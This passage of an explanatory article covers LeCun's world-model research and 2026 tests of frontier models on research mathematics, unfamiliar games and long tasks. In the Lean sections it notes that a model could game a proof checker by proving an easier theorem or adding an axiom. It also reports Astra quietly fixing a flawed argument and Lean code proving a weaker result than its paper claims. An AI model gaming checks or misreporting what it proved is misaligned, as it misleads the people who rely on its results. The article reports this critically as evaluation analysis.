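| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
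| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

V-JEPA 2 did better at picking up and placing an object than at grasping it, even though picking up an object requires grasping it. The extra goal pictures for the longer task may have helped, or 20 attempts may be too few for a reliable figure.

The researchers also tried planning with Cosmos, a model that generates video. Choosing each action took four minutes, and the robot never picked up and placed either object. This supports LeCun's view that embeddings make planning easier, at least on this robot.

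However, V-JEPA 2 looked only one action ahead in that comparison. For the pick-and-place tasks, people supplied pictures of the intermediate stages, and the software switched to the next picture after a fixed number of steps. People therefore did most of the planning that the mug example requires. Assran and colleagues explain that predictions become less accurate the further ahead the model looks, while the number of possible plans grows exponentially. World models thus have compounding errors similar to those LeCun criticises in language models, although a robot can limit them by observing its surroundings again after each move.

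### What AMI Labs and LeCun's collaborators have published

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* reports that the company plans a "universal world model" but has given no date for its first release.

That month LeCun and four co-authors also described LeWorldModel, which has only 15 million parameters and trains on a single graphics processor in a few hours. According to Agenda Digitale's *World model su GPU*, it succeeded on 86% to 96% of attempts at tasks such as pushing a block, and planned in about one second, compared with 47 seconds for an earlier world model. Training pushes the embeddings towards a bell-shaped distribution to prevent collapse, in which they all become the same. According to 鉅亨網's *楊立昆對了*, the model plans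 only about five steps ahead and has run only in simulation.

LeWorldModel can also detect physically impossible events, such as an object that jumps instantly to a new place. This is something like the fire lieutenant's surprise, which had no equivalent in GPT-2. It detects mismatches between the machine's predictions and what happens, but it could miss a flaw in the machine's own plan until the machine acts on it.

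In May 2026 LeCun and two colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a JEPA can recover the hidden variables behind its input, such as an object's position and speed. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) reports that results depended heavily on those conditions. The network's embeddings accounted for about 95% of the variation in a simulated arm's joint angles when the arm explored all its positions evenly, but never more than half when the data came from an arm pursuing a goal. A useful robot spends most of its time pursuing goals, so it may collect the wrong kind of data. Another preprint from the group that month found that existing world models are brittle.

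### Energy-based transformers

LeCun uses the word "energy" for a score of how badly two things fit together, such as a predicted outcome and a goal. Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*, applied the idea to text. An ordinary transformer produces its next-token probabilities in one pass. Theirs takes the text so far, x, together with a candidate prediction, y, and returns an energy E(x, y). It begins with a random prediction and improves it step by step:

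y ← y − α · ∂E(x, y)/∂y

The derivative shows which change to the prediction would raise the energy fastest, so the network changes the prediction in the opposite direction, by an amount that α controls. It repeats this until the energy stops falling. Like some looped transformers, it can spend more steps on harder tokens. It also gets a score for its current prediction at every step.

The motivation is that checking an answer is often easier than finding one. A person can follow a line drawn through a maze to see whether it reaches the exit, even if finding the route would have taken a long time. Cobbe and colleagues trained a separate network to check answers, while here one network learns to check answers and uses that ability to generate them.

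Gladstone and colleagues report that their models improved up to 35% faster than standard transformers as they added data, parameters or computing power. Extra computation at the time of use also improved their models' language modelling by 29% more than it improved a standard transformer's. The 35% is a difference in the rate of improvement, not in performance, and their models' basic predictions were sometimes worse than a standard transformer's. All of the models had fewer than a billion parameters, so nobody knows whether the advantage would last at the size of a frontier model.

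Unlike DeepSeek's reinforcement learning, this method needs no answer key, so it could in principle work on essays as well as equations. But the model learns to assign energy by training on ordinary text, so it might well give a low energy to a popular mistake, such as answering "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball question.

### A child's eyes and the internet's text

LeCun has another argument, about how much a machine can learn from text. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported a recent version of it on 30 November 2026. A typical large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, which is nearly all the public text on the internet. At three bytes per token, that is 60 to 90 terabytes, which LeCun rounds to 100. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes per second:

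16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 MB ≈ 115 TB

A small child has taken in about as much data through vision alone as the largest models get from text. LeCun concludes from this that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

The arithmetic is correct, but bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Successive moments of vision are nearly identical, and LeCun's own method discards much of what a camera records because it isn't worth predicting. People who are blind from birth also learn to reason, though they still learn about objects by touch. A large amount of video isn't enough by itself, either. V-JEPA 2 was trained on more than 60 times as many hours of video as the child has been awake, though at low resolution, and a robot using it still grasped a box only a quarter of the time.

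### The October 2026 study

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) offers more direct evidence against next-token prediction. The hypothesis is that as networks grow, those trained on different kinds of data, such as text and pictures, come to represent the world in the same way. Balestriero and LeCun both list AMI Labs among their affiliations, and they released code and a demonstration.

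They trained a text network with 109 million parameters on descriptions of 940 million web images. Each image had its original caption and two written by an image-captioning model. The network never saw the images. It learned to give two descriptions of the same image similar embeddings, while keeping the embeddings as a whole spread out.

The comparison with DINOv2, a vision network, used 1,024 captioned pictures. For each picture, it took the ten others that DINOv2 represented most similarly and the ten captions that the text network represented most similarly to that picture's caption, then counted how many matched. Chance would give an average of about 0.1 matches per picture.

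| Text network | Parameters | Average matches out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| JEPA | 109 million | 1.84 |
| Next-token prediction on the same texts | 109 million | 1.11 |
| Llama 3 | 70 billion | 1.51 |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 billion | 1.54 |

In the French press, *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d’un LLM* (Cadot, 2026) presented this as possible proof that size doesn't determine a language model's quality. The small network did beat Qwen, which is 660 times its size, but by about a third of a match in ten and on a measure unrelated to problem-solving. It also specialised in picture descriptions, while Qwen had to learn law, programming and everything else.

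Comparing the two small networks is more informative, since they had the same size and were trained on the same texts. In a smaller experiment, showing the next-token network two captions of the same image in a row hardly helped. The training objective therefore seems to matter a lot for this kind of agreement. However, the model that wrote most of the descriptions itself used a vision network, so the text already reflected how such a network represents images. Another training run, with a different setting, scored only 1.21.

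Balestriero and LeCun also prove that, under idealised conditions, separately trained JEPAs will agree up to a rotation of their embeddings. Xin Li (2026), in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, objects that the proof can fail in the case that motivates it. If training only requires two descriptions of one scene to match, nothing determines which scenes should be close together. One network could put dogs near wolves and another could put them near teapots, and both would satisfy the objective perfectly. The theorem also allows training pairs that link different but related scenes, but it then has to assume that there is only one best solution, which the experiments don't establish. Li accepts the experiments as evidence about which training pairs work better.

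The theorem also doesn't cover JEPAs with a learned predictor, which is the kind that V-JEPA 2's robot uses to plan.

### How defenders of language models reply

LeCun's compounding-error formula and his deliberate mode are about error-checking, while the comparison with a child and the October study are about knowledge of the physical world. A machine could have one without the other. R1 can recheck an equation without having seen a mug break, and V-JEPA 2 can predict how objects move but needs people to divide a task into stages.

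On error-checking, defenders of language models can reply that reasoning models already search and revise, by writing out one approach and abandoning it for another. LeCun's design would do this more explicitly by scoring every predicted outcome, but someone has to specify what makes an outcome bad. The robot is given a picture of the goal, and R1-Zero was trained with an answer key. Nobody has an equivalent for an essay, so the cost module faces much the same difficulty as reinforcement learning. LeCun proposed a few built-in costs and a critic that learns to predict future ones, but none of the systems described here shows that this works for written arguments.

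The usual reply about physical knowledge is that many leading models now train on pictures and sound as well as text. This only partly answers the comparison with a child, because LeCun also objects to how models learn from such data. World models and language models can work together, though. Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2 to a language model, and the combined system set records for its size on several video question-answering tests.

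Defenders also point out that no world model has matched reasoning models on abstract problems, which still appears to be true at the end of November 2026. The published JEPA results concern video, robots, simulated environments and the match between text and pictures, and none of the papers described here reports a score in competition maths or programming. Nobody designed these systems for algebra, so the lack of scores is not evidence that they would fail at it. But LeCun's claim that language models are a dead end is partly about reasoning, and his alternative for reasoning is still mostly a design.

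## 2026: tests on open mathematics, unfamiliar games and long tasks

In 2026 developers tested their strongest models on work that takes skilled people days or months. A single unnoticed error can ruin such work, so the results are the best evidence yet on sustained reasoning. They are weaker evidence on self-checking, because in many of the tests a program or a person caught the models' mistakes.

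### Ninety-eight per cent on one test and three on another

FrontierMath is a collection of several hundred unpublished maths problems assembled by the research group Epoch AI. Its hardest part, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems whose answers Epoch knows. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on Tier 4 for the model of that name, which the company began releasing in September. (OpenAI also paid for the creation of these problems, according to Epoch AI's *Open Problems*.)

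A system that only babbled probably couldn't do this. But a program marks only the final answers, so the score doesn't show whether Astra caught many mistakes or made few, or whether all of its reasoning was sound.

Problems that nobody has solved are a harder test. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who keeps a catalogue of more than 1,200 problems posed by Paul Erdős, picked 68 conjectures from it that were still open in August 2026 and that he thought difficult and important. In Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), five models had one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. Astra solved two, or 3%, and the other four models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

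### Why a Lean proof is an outside check

Epoch accepted only proofs written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A Lean proof spells out every step, and a small program called the kernel checks that each one follows from the axioms or from something already proved. If a model tries to prove the false equation 478 + 356 = 824, the kernel rejects the proof, however persuasive the model's explanation is. The kernel isn't a neural network and wasn't trained on the model's data, so it is not prone to the same mistakes.

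Lean is therefore part of the scaffold, like the calculator that catches a forgotten carry. When Lean rejects a step, the model can try again. Lean also identifies the good attempt among many bad ones.

A model could still cheat by proving an easier theorem or adding a convenient axiom. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) explains how a program called Comparator prevents this. Comparator compiles Epoch's statement of the problem separately from the model's submission, and accepts the submission only if it proves the identical statement from permitted axioms. It also runs the proof through the kernel again.

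The check is so strict that a wrong proof can't pass for a finished one. All failed attempts in the official run ended when the money or time ran out. Astra's low score therefore shows that it couldn't find most of the proofs or couldn't write them in Lean, but it is little evidence of whether Astra would have noticed a flaw without help.

Writing a proof in Lean can itself be a huge job. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem earlier in the year, the ordinary proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the paper could cite.

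Epoch also gave Astra further attempts with bigger budgets and different setups. It disproved problem 74 in all six attempts and proved problem 126 in all four, so those two solutions weren't flukes. It solved three more problems less reliably, two of them only once in three attempts. Another 172 attempts on the remaining problems all failed. The whole effort cost over $220,000 in computing.

By 29 October somebody had solved 17 of the 68. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release that month.

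### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it hadn't released, covering 372 groups of results. The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. An average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, and nearly all the results came from one agent answering one prompt. In August, by contrast, OpenAI's staff helped prepare the papers and Lean proofs for a smaller set of results, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

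OpenAI published 700 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts, and about 42% of their main results came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and warned that results without one might contain errors.

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others relied on. LeCun's formula describes this sort of failure. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

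Reports differ on who found the sign error. Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, credits outside experts, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said it found the problems in an internal audit. In both accounts, any checking the model did before publication missed the error.

Readers had barely started checking the 722 papers, so the three withdrawals are weak evidence of a low error rate. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be right or fixable, but he also expected some of the proofs without Lean versions to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the writing AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted it if a stranger had emailed it to him. Hector Pasten, in Chile, had a better opinion of how the papers he looked at cited other people's work.

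Bad writing makes mistakes harder to find. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who found one of his favourite problems among those solved but couldn't make sense of the paper. The writer also asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, about one of the high-profile results, and the model called it "a serious hallucination". The model may have caught an error or raised a false alarm, and only an expert or a Lean proof could settle which.

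Mathematicians had already met this problem in February, in a test called First Proof, which gave AI systems research questions with encrypted answers. Scientific American reported that some solutions that looked credible were in doubt almost as soon as the organisers revealed the answers. In the magazine's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto estimates that the models together solved about eight problems and also produced thousands of pages of garbage. The models would cite a published theorem as though it were stronger than it is, or make a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation. The skimming reader Constantin describes would accept such a proof, and a fairly careful reader might too.

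### When the Lean proof and the paper disagree

Even a valid Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the paper beside it is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with a small example. The theorem is that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave Astra this faulty argument for it:

p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)² ≥ 0

The factorisation is wrong, since at x = 0 the left side is 1 and the right side is −1. The correct one is (x − 1)²(x + 1), which immediately proves the theorem. When asked to translate the argument into Lean, Astra used the correct factorisation, and Lean accepted the proof. Because Astra had repaired the mistake, anyone who took Lean's acceptance as confirmation of the original argument would have been misled.

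Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between the paper and the Lean code for OpenAI's most famous result. The company claimed in September that a smooth fluid flow governed by the Navier–Stokes equations can break down in a finite time. In the paper, controlling a function takes four extra derivatives, but the code assumes five and so proves something weaker. Elsewhere, the code proves a different bound by a different argument.

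Bastounis and colleagues take the Lean code to show that the theorem is correct, but make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. A human referee still needs to check the written proof.

Astra also helped detect the error. When asked to look for discrepancies in the lemma with the extra derivatives, it found the mismatch in under three and a half minutes and traced it to the lines responsible. But the researchers had told it which lemma worried them, and Tyen and colleagues' experiments showed that a task becomes much easier when a model is told where to look.

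Outsiders can't check some results. On 26 October OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, rests on sound mathematics. OpenAI kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it.

### Learning a game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, the successor to the puzzles on which o3 did well, consists of simple turn-based games with no instructions. Unlike someone solving a maths problem, the player isn't told the goal. The player has to try things, work out the rules and the aim, and then plan a way to win. People can solve all of the games. The score depends partly on how many actions a player needs, so blind trial and error does badly.

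ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two scaffolds. Under the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories using OpenAI's own method. The widely quoted scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different settings for how much the model reasons, so it is better to compare within a row:

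| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Changing the scaffold raised the score by 36 points at maximum effort and by 80 points at low effort. The model's parameters were the same in both columns, so neither size nor training can explain these gains.

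The Provider Adapter leaves the reasoning to the model. It doesn't contain the rules of the games or evaluate plans, and only returns what the model had already worked out. The Standard harness is also a scaffold, and a rather harsh one, since the model loses everything except a page of notes between turns, while a person playing a game would remember more. Still, the lower score reveals a weakness, because Astra often failed to write down what it would need later. ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should be able to manage with the notes alone.

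The games themselves reveal some mistakes. For example, a player who wrongly expects a door to open will see it still shut on the next screen. Astra made good use of this feedback, and with the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

ARC Prize tried a third scaffold, called PRO-LONG, in which Astra could write and run programs. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra wrote one program to find routes, others to handle combat and patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what happened on screen. The last of these was an error detector that Astra built without being told to, though the evidence of errors came from the game. These games also have fixed rules and clear goals, and ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has reached human-level general intelligence.

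### How long a task a model can finish

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete, mostly in software. The length of a task is the time a skilled person needs for it. METR fits a curve to a model's successes and failures, of roughly this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon.

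A 50% success rate is a low standard for most work. In METR's original 2025 study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about an hour but an 80% horizon of only about 15 minutes, which implies that β is about 1. If the same curve held at higher success rates, the model would reach 99% reliability only on tasks that take a person about 36 seconds.

Time horizons have since grown so long that METR has trouble measuring them. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimated in May 2026 that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its tasks can't give reliable values above that. When a model succeeds at nearly every task, the estimate depends on a few of the longest ones.

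A lot of research can't be scored by a program. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to give a failure rate, but success at engineering alone is what we would expect if the agents rely on outside signals, since broken code produces an error message and a weak conclusion doesn't.

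OpenAI's own figures support this. The company announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern". But Help Net Security reported that people had to step in during more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours, so a success rate that includes those tasks partly reflects human help.

### Why nobody can say what produced the gains

OpenAI attributes Astra to years of research and "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". That could mean a much larger network, much more reinforcement learning, a new design, or all three. The company disclosed even less for the October manuscripts. It published neither the prompts nor the model's name, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, though it released ten summaries of the model's reasoning.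 Sutherland also wants it to publish the thousands of problems the model failed on.

Independent tests can isolate one factor at a time. ARC Prize kept the model fixed and changed the scaffold, so it could measure what the scaffold contributed. Epoch gave five models the same scaffold and budget, so Astra's two solutions must reflect something about Astra. But neither test can separate the effect of the network's size from the effects of its training or architecture, and only OpenAI has the information to do that.

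### Whether new ideas are needed

Informed people still disagree about whether present methods are enough, with so little disclosed. Some of their best-known statements also predate the 2026 results.

Gary Marcus still thinks language models are missing something. When OpenAI announced its result on the Erdős problem with the 18-page proof, Marcus (2026), in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, called it "clearly impressive" but told readers to check the details. In September he disputed that Astra amounted to general intelligence. In July 2025 he had argued that models such as o3 improved partly because their developers let them run code, the kind of symbolic component he had long said they needed. A model that relies on Lean would fit that argument.

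Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that general intelligence was about a decade away. He complained that models don't keep learning from experience. He also thinks reinforcement learning is crude because it rewards the wrong turns in a successful attempt, whereas a person would look back and work out which steps had helped.

A month later Ilya Sutskever, another of OpenAI's founders, told Patel that the age of scaling was giving way to a new age of research, because models generalise much worse than people do. His example, which resembles Constantin's complaint, was a coding assistant that fixes one bug by introducing another and, when told about the new one, brings back the first. He thought part of the answer might be a better sense, halfway through a task, of whether it is going well.

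In December 2025, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he wanted to push scaling as far as it would go. He thought it might be enough, but suspected that one or two more breakthroughs would be necessary. He had earlier pointed to models that win medals at the maths olympiad but make mistakes on school problems.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic is the most confident in present methods. In February 2026 he told Patel that he still believed, as he had written in 2017, that computing power, data and a suitable training objective matter far more than clever techniques. His main reason was that reinforcement learning improves with more computing as steadily as next-token prediction did. Part of his disagreement with Sutskever is over the word "scaling", which Amodei applies to larger runs of reinforcement learning and Sutskever said he would not.
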